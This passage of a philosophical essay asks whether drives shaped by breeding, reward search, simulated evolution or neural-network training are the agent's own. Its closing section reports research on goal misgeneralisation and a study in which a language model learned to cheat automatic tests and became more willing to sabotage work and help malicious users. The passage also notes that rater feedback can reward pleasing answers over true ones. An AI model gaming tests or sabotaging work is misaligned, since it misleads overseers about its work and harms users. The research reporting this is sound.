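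Natural selection resembles the jailer in that it corrects deviations. When mutations move some rats' glucose set-points too far up or down, those rats tend to leave fewer descendants, and the population returns to roughly where it was. The experimenter's program would also arrive near 60 whether its first robots were set around 20 or around 95. Yaffe allows that tracking need not involve an intention. Selection corrects lineages and never a living rat, but the engineer who has gone abroad doesn't correct a living robot either.

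Someone who intends a drive can choose its target freely. Selection can only favour set-points that help rats leave descendants, which usually requires them to stay alive and reasonably well. If longer corridors meant that robots needed 75 to keep working, the experimenter's program would probably find 75. An engineer could still keep 60 because she likes round numbers, or choose 2 to see what happens. So if someone intended a drive, that may be a reason to check whether it serves the agent.

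Ordinary people seem to give weight to a manipulator's intention, at least when they assign blame. De Marco and Cyr describe a 2015 study by Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw in which people's judgements of blame differed slightly depending on whether manipulated characters did what the manipulator intended or something accidental. In a 2017 study, Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo compared stories about two businessmen who kill. The first kills because someone has drugged him to make him desperately want to. The second kills after a nut falls into his coffee and he overturns the table. De Marco and Cyr object that the presence of a manipulator is not the only difference between the stories, since the drug changes the first man far more than the nut changes the second.

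De Marco and Cyr offer further cases in which the result differs from what the manipulator intended. In one, the psychologists go to the wrong address and give Sally the values they meant for somebody called Hallie. Sally seems no more responsible for the murder that follows than if they had meant to manipulate her. An engineer could make the same mistake by loading a set-point into the wrong robot. It would be strange if the drive were more that robot's own merely because the engineer had meant the set-point for another.

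### Animals that people bred to be hungry

People have long been changing animals' drives, so we don't need to rely on examples involving goddesses. Labradors are known for their appetite and often become fat. In 2016 the veterinary researcher Eleanor Raffan and her colleagues reported that some Labradors lack a short stretch of the gene *POMC*, which the body uses to make substances that help signal fullness. About 23 per cent of the Labradors they sampled carried at least one copy of the variant. Dogs weighed about two kilograms more on average for each copy they carried, and owners' answers to a questionnaire showed that carriers were more interested in food.

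Among 81 assistance dogs, 76 per cent carried the variant. Trainers reward dogs with food, so a hungrier puppy may be easier to teach and more likely to be chosen for breeding. Raffan and her colleagues could not show that this was the cause. If it was, people selected for trainable dogs without intending the variant, which was unknown until Raffan's team found it. The dogs' appetite would then resemble the evolved robot's 60, which nobody had in mind but which resulted from what somebody was selecting for.

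In a closer study published in 2024, Raffan's group offered dogs a tin of food every twenty minutes until the dogs stopped eating. Carriers ate no more than other Labradors. But three hours after breakfast, carriers tried harder to get at a sausage in a clear box with holes in the lid. They also used about a quarter less energy at rest. The variant apparently makes dogs hungrier between meals without increasing the amount they need to feel full.

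Meat chickens are a harsher example. Breeders selected them for growth, which also increased their appetite. In 2003 Gerald Havenstein and colleagues compared a strain kept unselected since 1957 with a commercial strain from 2001, each on the feed of its time. At six weeks the older strain weighed about 0.54 kilograms and the modern one about 2.67. The researchers attributed 85 to 90 per cent of the difference to genetics.

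Farmers slaughter most of these chickens at around six weeks, but the parent birds, known as broiler breeders, have to live long enough to lay. If they ate freely, they would become obese and lame, more would die, and they would produce fewer chicks, so farmers ration their food. In 1993 John Savory and colleagues found that growing broiler breeders on a commercial programme ate only a quarter to a third of what they would have eaten with free access. In tests where birds had to work for food, the rationed birds' motivation to eat was nearly four times that of freely fed birds that had gone without food for 72 hours.

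Welfare scientists who criticise rationing and producers who defend it seem to agree that the hunger is the birds' own. They disagree about whether the alternatives would be worse for the birds. If the hunger belonged to the breeding company because the company had selected for it, it would be hard to see why leaving it unsatisfied was bad for the chickens. In Frankfurt's terms, the hunger is literally the chickens' own, but it cannot be theirs in the stronger sense because a chicken cannot take a view of its own desires.

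Hunger doesn't serve broiler breeders, though, because a bird that ate all it wanted would be worse off. People control the circumstances that make this conflict permanent. Schlosser thinks it matters little if someone arranges a single situation that brings out a person's existing character, but a great deal if someone arranges everything that forms and tests that character. Broiler breeders are in roughly the second position, since companies choose their genes and farmers choose their food, light and companions. This is a good reason to say that the birds have almost no control over their lives, but not that their hunger belongs to someone else.

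Breeders only strengthened a hunger that natural selection had already given chickens, which limits what the example can prove. It shows that a drive can remain an animal's own after people have changed its strength for their purposes, but not that a machine could have a drive of its own that people built from nothing. Still, if a drive stopped being an animal's own whenever someone intended its present strength, the chickens' hunger should at least partly cease to be their own, yet it seems to be fully theirs.

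### Servants who want to serve

The chicken case suggests that a drive can be an animal's own even if giving the animal that drive was wrong. Philosophers who discuss artificial minds have often treated whether a drive is the agent's own and whether it was wrong to create it as a single issue. They mostly write about future machines that, unlike the battery robot, would matter morally as people do.

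Steve Petersen defended artificial servants in a 2007 article and again in "Designing People to Serve" (2012). He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can build an artificial person to any specification, including one who loves doing laundry. Petersen argues that such a person would not be a slave, because nobody would force her to act against her wishes. Her love of laundry would come from her designer, but ordinary people's desires come from evolution and upbringing, which they didn't choose either. Petersen is applying the reasoning behind Dennett's survival robot to the question of whether to build servants.

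Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, by contrast, used Mele's historical account in 2019 to argue that even a robot with all the capacities needed for moral agency would not be autonomous, because of how it got its values. But Mele's account depends on the manipulators having bypassed something, such as Sally's kind values and her ability to defend them. A robot that had its values from the first moment had no earlier values to lose, so its case is more like Ernie's than Sally's. De Marco and Cyr point out that an account based on bypassing cannot explain why Ernie would lack responsibility.

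Hakli and Mäkelä might answer that the robot's designers prevented it from ever having values of its own. But a child does not choose her first desires either. As she grows up, she can question some of them and drop others. If a robot could do this too, its values would gradually come to depend on its own judgement, whoever had supplied the first ones. If it could not, the problem would be its present inability, which an evolved robot could share.

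In a 2020 paper on how to design machines that deserve as much moral consideration as people, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe Sun Probe, a conscious machine whose makers designed it to want to dive into the Sun and send back data until it burns up. Sun Probe goes gladly, but Schwitzgebel and Garza think there would be something seriously wrong with making it this way. They propose that designers give such machines an appropriate sense of their own worth and the freedom to explore values other than those they started with.

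One can agree with them without denying that the desire is Sun Probe's own. It is part of the machine and governs what it does, and Sun Probe would endorse it if asked. The objection is that its makers, for their own benefit, gave it a desire that will destroy it and left it unable to reconsider. The chickens' case is similar in this respect. A mother rat who dies defending her pups also has a drive that can destroy her, but there is nobody to blame for giving it to her.

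In 2025 Adam Bales argued in "Against Willing Servitude" that if advanced AI systems came to have moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Petersen's comparison with evolution is a weak defence against this charge. Evolution cannot violate anyone's autonomy because it cannot do wrong, whereas a designer can foresee the results of her choices, consider other designs and refrain. A parent who deliberately raised a daughter to want nothing except to wait on him would have wronged her, and could not excuse himself by saying that everyone's wishes come from somewhere. But that would not make the daughter's wishes his. People who wanted to help her would have to start from what she now wanted, and so would anyone dealing with a willing servant, including one that acquired its desires through training rather than explicit programming.

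## 2009 to 2026: searching for reward functions, and what the experimenter still chooses

A designer who knows what she wants an agent to do still has to choose what to reward it for, and the best reward need not be for the thing she wants. An owner who wants clean floors could reward her robot for cleaning, for charging or for exploring the building, and it isn't obvious which reward would leave the floors cleanest. In 2009 the computer scientists Satinder Singh and Andrew Barto and the psychologist Richard Lewis proposed searching through possible reward functions to find the one that best serves the designer's goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues described the method more fully the next year in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

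Singh and colleagues were trying to explain why animals do things for their own sake. Around 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow found that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward. A liking for exploration seems to be inborn, presumably because it helped earlier animals survive and breed. Hull's drive theory implied instead that the monkeys had learned to associate the puzzles with food or some other basic satisfaction. But children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned much of this kind, and animals stay interested in exploring even when it leads to no food, whereas a learned reward soon fades. Singh and colleagues wanted to know whether a search for good rewards would give a machine a similar liking.

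### Choosing a reward by its results

Their method, the *optimal reward framework*, starts with an agent that learns in a fixed way, a list of reward functions it could learn from, a set of environments with a probability for each, and a fitness function that scores a whole lifetime. The agent lives many lives with each reward function, in environments drawn at random. The best reward function is the one with the highest average fitness:

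r* = argmax over r of E[F(life of an agent that learns from r)]

Here F is the fitness function, E is the average over environments and over chance events within a life, and "argmax over r" means the reward function that makes this average largest. The agent tries to maximize its own reward and never uses F. The experimenter uses F to compare the lives that result.

The list of candidate rewards must include one that copies fitness, so the best reward on the list can never do worse than that one. Experiments are needed to test whether another reward does better.

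Suppose the battery robot's fitness is the amount of work it does, and charging now will let it do 100 points' worth of extra work forty steps later. If each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before, those points are worth only 100 × 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5, when the robot decides whether to charge. A robot rewarded only for work would therefore have little incentive to learn to charge. With an added reward for charging, it would learn sooner and might do more work.

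### Boxes and worms

The agent in the first experiment lived on a grid of 36 squares with boxes in two corners. Each closed box contained food. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. An open box had a 1 in 10 chance of closing again at each step. Fitness was the number of meals in a life of 10,000 steps.

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning values to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. The best one gave 0.7 for having just eaten if both boxes were open and 0.3 if one was closed. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box, and a slightly negative reward in other hungry states. With this reward, the agent ran back and forth and ate from both boxes, whereas with the best reward that depended only on eating, it mostly waited by one box until the box closed.

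In another version of the experiment, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best reward function again favoured opening them, though only by penalising this less than other hungry states. The agent spent its early life opening empty boxes, so it had already learned to move between them when the food appeared.

In the second experiment, a worm lay at the end of one of three short corridors, and the agent could detect it only by reaching its square. Whenever the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The agent planned its moves with a model built from its own experience, on the false assumption that its current observations contained all the relevant information. The model therefore predicted worms in places where the agent had found them before, even if the agent had just eaten the one there.

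The reward was a weighted sum of two parts. The first was 1 when the agent had just eaten and 0 otherwise. The second was 1 − 1/c, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place, so repeating an action there after two steps scored 0.5 and after a hundred steps scored 0.99. Singh and colleagues averaged the results over 200 lives of 10,000 steps.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
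|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Copies fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded for exactly what the experimenters wanted ate less than a fiftieth as many worms as one that moved at random, because it usually got stuck.

These experiments show that rewarding something other than fitness can lead to much higher fitness, but they are less informative about where such a reward comes from. Singh and colleagues included novelty because they had already worked out that the agent would need to keep exploring, so the search only had to find how much weight to give it. They did not use mutation or inheritance. They call their approach evolutionary because, like natural selection, it selects rewards by lifetime fitness over many environments.

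### Why a limited learner needs other rewards

The agent with the boxes didn't live long enough to learn the best behaviour. Given unlimited time in an unchanging world, a suitable learner with a simple reward for meals would do as well as possible. More time would not have helped the agent looking for worms, because its model left out something it needed to remember. In each case, a different reward made up for the learner's limitations.

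In 2006, the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion about people. They argued that a creature that fully understood how the world worked would do best if it wanted only to have as many descendants as possible, but that a creature without that understanding does better if it also wants things like food and sex.

A rat wants food rather than grandchildren partly because she can't learn from experience which meals will lead to grandchildren, since she will probably be dead before they are born. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between doing something for its own sake and doing it for a reward. Sex is more closely connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it.

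It also means that an agent can want something its designer doesn't. In their textbook, Richard Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell a robot what to achieve, not how. The best rewards in these experiments break that rule. The experimenters wanted meals, and the agent ended up with a liking for opening boxes, even empty ones. But the agent has this liking only because it led to more meals, which the experimenters were counting.

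### Births and deaths instead of a score

Experimenters can remove their own goal by letting births and deaths replace the fitness function, as Ackley and Littman did. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020) point out in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* that the best reward keeps changing in such a world, because each creature's prospects depend on what the others are learning to do.

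Abrantes and colleagues nevertheless wrote a fixed reward themselves, designed to favour the survival and copying of each agent's genes, including the copies its relatives carry. They joke that this reward is "given by God", since it comes from outside the agent and could exist only in a simulation. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (2026) also combines births and deaths with a reward that its experimenters wrote. Its agents earn the change in their energy, plus 0.2 for a birth and minus 0.5 for starving. If a parent has 0.6 units of energy before a birth, and it and its child have 0.5 between them afterwards, the reward for the birth is −0.1 + 0.2, or 0.1. Agents can therefore learn to divide even when repeated division is bad for the population. The reward does not evolve in either study.

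The reward does evolve in a third study. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates creatures that gain energy by eating and lose it by living and moving. By the paper's formula, a creature with no energy has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying at each step, one with 20 units about 1 in 200, and one with 40 units about 1 in 6,000. Age adds to the risk. Creatures with more energy are more likely to reproduce, and a parent gives 40 per cent of its energy to its child. The child also inherits its parent's reward values for eating a piece of food and for effort, with small random changes.

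Kanagawa and Doya expected creatures to evolve a liking for food and a dislike of effort, something like fatigue. The liking for food evolved from random starting values, but the reward for effort evolved to either slightly negative or strongly positive values. They found the positive values surprising because creatures that enjoy moving waste energy when they forage. Scarcer food, or food that moved around periodically, led to smaller rewards for effort.

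### Fear of predators and a liking for pits

In a sequel, Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, divided the creatures into prey, which eat food that appears at random places, and predators, which eat prey. A predator gets 60 per cent of the energy of any prey it catches. A creature dies at once if its energy falls below zero. Otherwise its risk of dying rises with age and with lack of energy. The chance of having a child at each step is

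b(e) = κ / (1 + exp(ζ − βe))

where *e* is the creature's energy and the other letters are constants that the experimenters set. The chance is close to zero at low energy and levels off at 1 in 1,000. Prey need roughly 20 to 30 units to reproduce, and predators 240 to 260.

Each creature learns by trial and error from a reward with four inherited weights:

reward = w_eat × n + 0.01 × w_act × m + 0.1 × w_prey × p + 0.1 × w_pred × q

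Here *n* is the number of items eaten in that step, and *m* is effort, from 0 to 1. The closeness of the nearest prey is *p* and that of the nearest predator is *q*, each ranging from 0 (none in range) to 1 (touching). A prey animal with a w_pred of −20 loses 2 points of reward for every step in which a predator touches it. Because its sense of danger is part of its reward, it can learn that predators are bad without being eaten.

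All the weights began close to zero. A child received its parent's weights with random changes, mostly small but a few large. It inherited nothing its parent had learned, so each newborn had to learn to move and feed from scratch.

These rewards, like the preference for plants in Ackley and Littman's creatures, don't grow with hunger, so they are closer to fixed likes and dislikes than to drives. The creature still needs energy within the simulation, and selection tends to favour likes and dislikes that lead it to get enough.

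Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for about 10 million steps each. In three runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which they compare to fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive one, together with a strong liking for other prey. Living in groups may have protected these prey well enough that they didn't need to fear predators. A run in which the prey split into two lineages supports this explanation. One lineage tended to live in larger groups and had a mainly positive reward for seeing predators. Members of the other were more often alone and turned away from predators more sharply, and this second lineage was larger by the end.

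Giving predators larger mouths made prey evolve stronger fear and a stronger liking for company. In most of these runs, the predators evolved a *negative* reward for eating, even though they needed to eat to survive. They still caught enough prey, perhaps because a large mouth catches prey that the predator merely bumps into. In a run where predators had a strong liking for eating and for seeing prey, the prey population collapsed and the predators died out, so a weaker drive to hunt may have helped predator lineages last.

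As a control, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits that took 10 units of energy from a creature on contact, which they expected to be a serious loss. In all five runs where the population survived (it died out in two others), the creatures evolved a *positive* reward for being near pits. Many creatures died at the pits, but food tended to collect around them, so approaching them was worth the risk.

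Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunters were important in the evolution of fear. But their control, which used pits instead of predators, doesn't isolate hunting, because pits don't move, are less deadly, never multiply and have food around them. It would be useful to test pits with the food spread evenly.

In these simulations, a reward can change only from parent to child. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* describes simulated entities whose reward functions change while they learn, without outside intervention. The population gives up a behaviour that was rewarded at first but turned out to be harmful. The agent's own activity comes closer to producing these changes, although someone still has to supply the rule for making them.

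### Rewards that a language model writes

The prey could evolve only four weights, because the experimenters had written the rest of the formula. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, allow much more variety by having a language model write each reward as a short computer program. The environment and the training method stay fixed.

Their system keeps a population of pairs, each with a reward program and a *policy*, the behaviour an agent learned from that reward. After training, the system scores every policy on every reward. A pair survives only if its policy does better on its reward than any other policy in the population, and better than random movement. If a policy trained to run fast keeps the body more level than the policy trained to keep it level, the system removes the pair that rewards staying level.

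One copy of the language model, the Planner, examines the scores, chooses surviving rewards as parents and writes instructions for new ones. A second copy, the Mutator, turns the instructions into code. The system then trains a new policy from scratch on each new reward.

Bolouri and colleagues tested the system on a card game without rules and on three simulated bodies: a cart balancing a pole, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah". They discarded the tasks that normally come with these bodies. On the cheetah, the surviving rewards included ones for crawling low and for jumping on the spot. Their clearest example is a cheetah that learned to run backwards smoothly.

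They present such behaviours as having evolved without any target. But the description of the cheetah they gave the language model includes "running backward" as an example of an interesting objective, so the backward gallop may have come from a person's suggestion. They also instructed the Mutator to keep rewards simple and to produce diverse behaviour. The choice of language model mattered too. In the card game, the final diversity score was 110 per cent higher with Gemini 4 Argon than with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

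Nothing in this system corresponds to a rat's need for food. A policy does not run out of energy, and a pair "survives" only in the sense that the program keeps it for the next generation. The designers wanted a varied collection of behaviours to reuse on later tasks, and they tested it on ten card tasks fixed in advance. After 10,000 training episodes, a controller that chose among 15 evolved policies did better than an agent trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in about 62 per cent of comparisons, counting a tie as half. This comparison leaves out the computation needed to evolve the policies, but it shows that the collection was useful to its designers.

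### Design at one remove

| What people chose | Singh and colleagues | Kanagawa and Doya, 2025 | Bolouri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness score | Meals or worms eaten in a lifetime | None, but they wrote the rules for births and deaths | No task score, but a rule for which rewards survive |
| Energy costs | None | Costs of living and moving, and the energy needed to reproduce | None |
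| Possible rewards | Values for hunger and box states, or weights on eating and novelty | Weights on eating, effort and nearby creatures or pits | Programs that pass the checks, with suggestions in the instructions |
| Mutation rule | None, since they searched the list directly | Random changes to each weight | A language model rewrites rewards to order |
| Environment | Two small grid worlds | A square world with food, and either predators or pits | A card game and three simulated bodies |

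A critic could conclude from this table that evolving a drive is only an indirect way of designing it, because the experimenter chooses the conditions that will produce it. Some of the details support this view. Singh and colleagues chose how often boxes closed so that running between them would work better than waiting. Kanagawa and Doya adjusted their settings until prey and predators could both last long enough to evolve. In the version with the most food, populations died out so often that the researchers used only 5 of 13 runs. None of their creatures could have evolved a liking for novelty, because the reward formula had no term for it.

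However, conditions also constrain evolution in nature. Keeping a small body warm takes a lot of energy, and no rat could evolve to live on sunlight within any reasonable number of generations. The available mutations depend on the genes that rats already have. If such conditions were enough to make a drive designed, the rat's hunger would be designed too, even though no one set its conditions. The critic therefore has to rely on the fact that a person set the conditions in the simulation.

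The experimenter may not know what will result, and may not want it. Kanagawa and Doya were surprised by the liking for effort in one study and for pits in the other. Experimenters who want their simulated predators to survive have no reason to want greedy ones that eat all the prey. It seems wrong to say the researchers designed a liking for pits into the creatures when they had put the pits there to see whether the creatures would learn to fear them.

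But the test is whether the result depends on what the experimenter was trying to get, not whether she foresaw it. The experimenter who evolved the robot's 60 didn't foresee it either, but it served her score. Likewise, a publisher who holds a competition for a book cover doesn't know what the winning cover will look like, but it will be one she likes.

### Changing the aim and keeping the world

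This suggests a test. Keep the world the same, change what the designer is aiming for, and see whether the drive changes.

If the experimenter scored robots by how long their batteries lasted instead of how many hours they worked, the evolved set-point would probably change, and the same program in the same building might settle on 50. Existing results from the two-box experiment show a similar dependence on the experimenter's choice. Some rewards kept both boxes open more often than the winning reward did, but they left the agent less time to eat. If Singh and colleagues had scored agents by how often both boxes were open instead of how much they ate, one of those rewards would have won.

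Even if Kanagawa and Doya had wanted fearless animals for a video game, the prey would have evolved exactly the same weights when they ran the same program with the same random numbers. No part of the program refers to whether anyone wants the prey to be afraid.

Habitats falls closer to the battery robot, because its designers wrote their aim into the instructions. The Planner receives a measure of how diverse the population is, and its instructions tell it to explore more radically when diversity is low. When Bolouri and colleagues removed the Planner and left the environments as they were, the average diversity of the final populations fell from 0.38 to 0.22. This is a rough version of the test, because there were only three runs in each environment and removing the Planner also changed which parents had offspring and how many. A better version would keep the Planner and change only its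 instructions, for example to ask for movements that save energy.

One objection to the video-game example is that someone who wanted fearless prey would probably change the world too. She might shrink the predators' mouths, check whether the prey were still afraid, and repeat until they weren't. Her aim would then affect the prey's weights through the size of the mouths, so the test has to include the adjustments made before the final run. Kanagawa and Doya adjusted their settings to keep both populations alive, then reported whatever weights evolved, including the liking for predators. That is good evidence that they weren't steering towards fear, although their adjustments may have affected how much fear evolved.

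It can also be hard to tell what belongs to the world and what belongs to the designer's aim. A critic could argue that the rule linking energy to births is really a fitness score, since it rewards creatures for gathering energy. One could answer by asking which parts of the system the designer would rewrite if her aim changed. The battery robot's experimenter would rewrite her score. Someone who wanted fearless prey might alter the predators' mouths but leave the birth rule alone. The more of what produced a drive the designer would rewrite, the more designed that drive would be.

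By this standard, evolution in a simulation leaves more room for design than evolution with physical robots. A programmer can change how much energy each movement uses, whereas Floreano and Mondada could not change the friction of the Khepera's wheels without altering the robot or the floor.

A drive that clearly depends on the designer's aim may still belong to the agent, as the hunger of broiler chickens does. It may also depend on the agent's situation. One can check by reversing the test, so that the aim stays the same and what endangers the agent changes. Simulated prey became more afraid of predators when the predators had larger mouths, although Kanagawa and Doya's research question was the same. The evolved robot's set-point would also change if its building did, but the 60 that the engineer typed in would not.

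## 2012 to 2026: whether training a neural network gives it drives of its own

Engineers usually train a single large neural network instead of breeding one from a population, and nobody types a set-point into it. Starting with random weights, they measure how badly the network does on some examples, adjust each weight slightly in the direction calculated to improve the network's performance, and repeat this many thousands of times. An engineer writes the measure, much as the experimenter in artificial evolution writes a fitness function, but the network has no ancestors and leaves no offspring. If the rat's hunger gets its function from a history of selection, it matters whether training is a kind of selection.

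### Being kept in preference to rivals

Millikan and Neander hold that selection gives functions directly only to things that form lineages, as hearts and genes do. Brains are a difficult case for this view. When someone learns to read, part of her brain specialises in recognising written words. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have shaped that part for reading, and connections between brain cells do not reproduce, so they do not form lineages.

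Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, drops the requirement of reproduction. On his theory, a trait's function is the activity that helped it spread, or merely last, over others in the same population. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, gives the example of an infant who learns that a piercing cry brings her father more reliably than a softer one. The piercing cry wins out because it attracts him, so attracting him is its function.

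The rivals are essential to the theory. *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson 2012) illustrates this with experiments from the 1960s, in which David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye for several months. Most cells in the visual cortex normally respond to both eyes, but in these kittens they came to respond only to the eye that could see. Kittens reared in the dark, with both eyes idle, kept nearly normal responses to both. So disuse alone does not explain why the deprived eye lost its connections. The other eye's connections displaced them, perhaps by taking up more of a limited growth factor.

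Garson calls this *neural selection* and contrasts it with *neural construction*, in which two cells that often fire together become more strongly connected and nothing else has to weaken. He thinks selection can give the brain new functions, while construction can at most amplify existing ones.

If the theory didn't require rivals, it would also cover too much. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach and leave the hard ones, but a rock's hardness isn't *for* resisting waves. Garson's 2024 version therefore requires members of a population to affect one another's prospects by using shared resources, as mice do when they eat from the same supply of food. Rocks can grind each other down, but they don't affect each other by using shared resources.

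### Ten settings or one

The battery robot shows how close training can come to selection without meeting Garson's condition. Suppose a robot with a set-point of *s* loses (s − 60)² minutes of work a month. The experimenter simulates ten robots, with set-points of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and has room to keep only two. She keeps the robots set at 55 and 65, which lose 25 minutes each.

Her colleague has one robot, which loses 1,600 minutes with a set-point of 20. He calculates that near 20 each extra point would save about 80 minutes, and he raises the set-point by a tenth of that number, to 28. At 28, each extra point would save 64 minutes, so he raises it by 6.4, to 34.4. After ten such steps the set-point is 55.7, and after twenty it is 59.5. This is *gradient descent*, the method engineers use to train neural networks, applied to one number instead of billions.

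The experimenter compared 55 with other values. She discarded 45 because 55 and 65 did better, and would have kept it if the other nine had been worse. Her colleague replaced 20 with 28, but he wasn't choosing between them as candidates, and he never tried 27 or 29. By Garson's standard, then, the 55 has the function of keeping the robot at work and the 55.7 does not. Gradient descent on a single number looks more like neural construction.

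However, the colleague could have found his slope by running the robot at 19 and at 21, which would have lost 1,681 and 1,521 minutes, and moving towards the better setting. That would have been a small competition between the two settings. Calculating the slope gives him the same information without running the robot at either.

The experimenter could also have changed her rule to keep every setting that lost less than 100 minutes. She would have kept the same two, 55 and 65, but no setting's survival would have depended on any other's, as with the rocks on the beach. It would be strange if changing the rule this way made the robot's drive less its own. Garson offers his theory as an account of biological functions, and it may be a good one, but it is a poor test of ownership.

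A trained network's behaviours may still compete with one another. Garson notes that some models of the brain hold the total strength of a cell's inputs constant, so that strengthening one connection weakens the others. Similarly, in networks that choose between actions, the probabilities of the actions commonly must add up to 1. If a robot with a low battery is equally likely to charge and to keep working, and training raises the probability of charging to 0.7, the probability of working falls to 0.3. The two actions compete for the robot's time. In a discussion of drug addiction, Garson holds that reinforcing one behaviour over another is enough to give it a function, even if the underlying synapses change only by construction. By the same reasoning, the robot's trained disposition to charge could have a function although none of its individual weights does.

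The philosopher Brandon Conley, one of Garson's critics, would reach a similar result by using Millikan's derived functions, without appealing to rivals. In the brain, a synapse can get its function from the mechanism that produced it. In the robot, the training program exists to produce useful settings, so the 55.7 would get its function from the program, and the program from the engineers who wrote it. On this view, training has the same status as typing in a number, whereas on Garson's view it can have the same status as an infant's learning to cry.

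In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the British philosopher Nicholas Shea allows a function to come from any of several sources. The system must produce some outcome robustly, in varied circumstances, and there must be an appropriate explanation of why it does. That explanation can be natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival or, for artefacts, deliberate design. The typed 60, the 55 and the 55.7 therefore all qualify, provided the robot reliably keeps itself charged in different buildings. Shea wanted to explain how internal states represent things, and for that purpose the source of a function may not matter. For the same reason, his account doesn't tell us whether a trained drive is more the agent's own than a typed one.

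### What human feedback trains a model to do

Engineers usually train a language model in stages. First it learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast amount of human writing. Then, in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rank several of its answers to the same question, and a second network learns to predict the rankings. The engineers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network rates highly.

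Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that this feedback can give a model's states meanings that don't depend on anyone's interpretation. The function of predicting the next word concerns only text. But if people rank true answers above false ones, the model's score depends on facts about the world. The model acquires the function of producing true statements, and a false one is a failure by that standard. They think even a few examples in a prompt can set a temporary standard of this kind, without changing any weights.

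One difficulty is that people reward answers they believe to be true. If the raters share a mistaken belief about the capital of Australia, the model will get a higher reward for "Sydney" than for "Canberra". So its answers may have the function of getting high ratings from people, or from the network that imitates them, and truth matters only as far as raters can detect it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that truth helps explain most of the successful answers, just as calories help explain the taste for sweetness, even though saccharin also satisfies it.

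Either way, a function of telling the truth would not be a drive to tell it. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that these models understand anything or have minds. The function also benefits the people who ask the questions, so it would not serve the model unless the model had something at stake in being right.

### Labelling pictures and pursuing goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that some kinds of training give a system goals and others give it only functions. His example of a system without goals is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the network labels a picture, the program supplies the correct label, and the network's weights shift to make that label more likely. Few people would call AlexNet an agent, yet it meets Dretske's conditions for agency, since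 it learns to respond to an internal state that correlates with pandas, partly because of that correlation.

Butlin explains the difference by what an output leads to. AlexNet's label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action affects what the system meets afterwards, and the system can learn to act for the sake of later rewards. Take a robot that, when its battery is low, can either work for 1 point and then go flat, or charge for no points. Suppose it has learned to expect 10 points once it has a full battery, and counts each later step at nine-tenths. The first time it charges, the learning rule compares its old estimate of charging, 0, with what charging led to:

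0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9

If it moves its estimate halfway towards this figure, it now rates charging at 4.5 and continuing to work at 1. It charges because of what charging makes possible. Butlin thinks this kind of instrumental behaviour, added to Dretske's conditions, is enough for a minimal kind of agency.

A language model that has only learned to predict text is closer to AlexNet, since the next word in a book stays the same whatever the model guesses. If engineers then train it by reinforcement to complete a long task, such as repairing a program, its situation is like the robot's, because a change it makes early on affects what it finds later. So on Butlin's account, two models of the same design could differ in whether they have goals because they were trained differently.

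Butlin has since argued that a system which also uses a model of its surroundings to search ahead can act for reasons. Others require more than reinforcement learning for any kind of agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats the ability to model the possible outcomes of one's actions as the essential property, in machines as well as organisms. The charging robot has only a stored number for each action, so it might fail this test, though a robot that planned its route would pass. Wong (2025) complains that researchers mostly assume artificial agency without asking how it is possible. Butlin's answer explains how a system comes to pursue something, but not whether the pursuit benefits the system.

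Whether a trained network feels anything is a separate question, since a robot could learn to charge itself without ever feeling relief when it does. In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what a system would need, in addition to consciousness, to have experiences that feel good or bad. He starts from the idea that such experiences represent things as to be obtained or avoided.

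### Goals that nobody meant

Training can also give a system a goal that its designers did not want. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles and earns a reward by touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*. Running to the end and going for the coin had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards could not favour one over the other.

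In another of their games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers supplied many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use.

Similar results have since appeared in far more capable systems. In late 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported training a language model on programming tasks whose automatic tests it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and it also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users, though neither had been rewarded. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The same rewards therefore produced different dispositions depending on the instructions that accompanied them.

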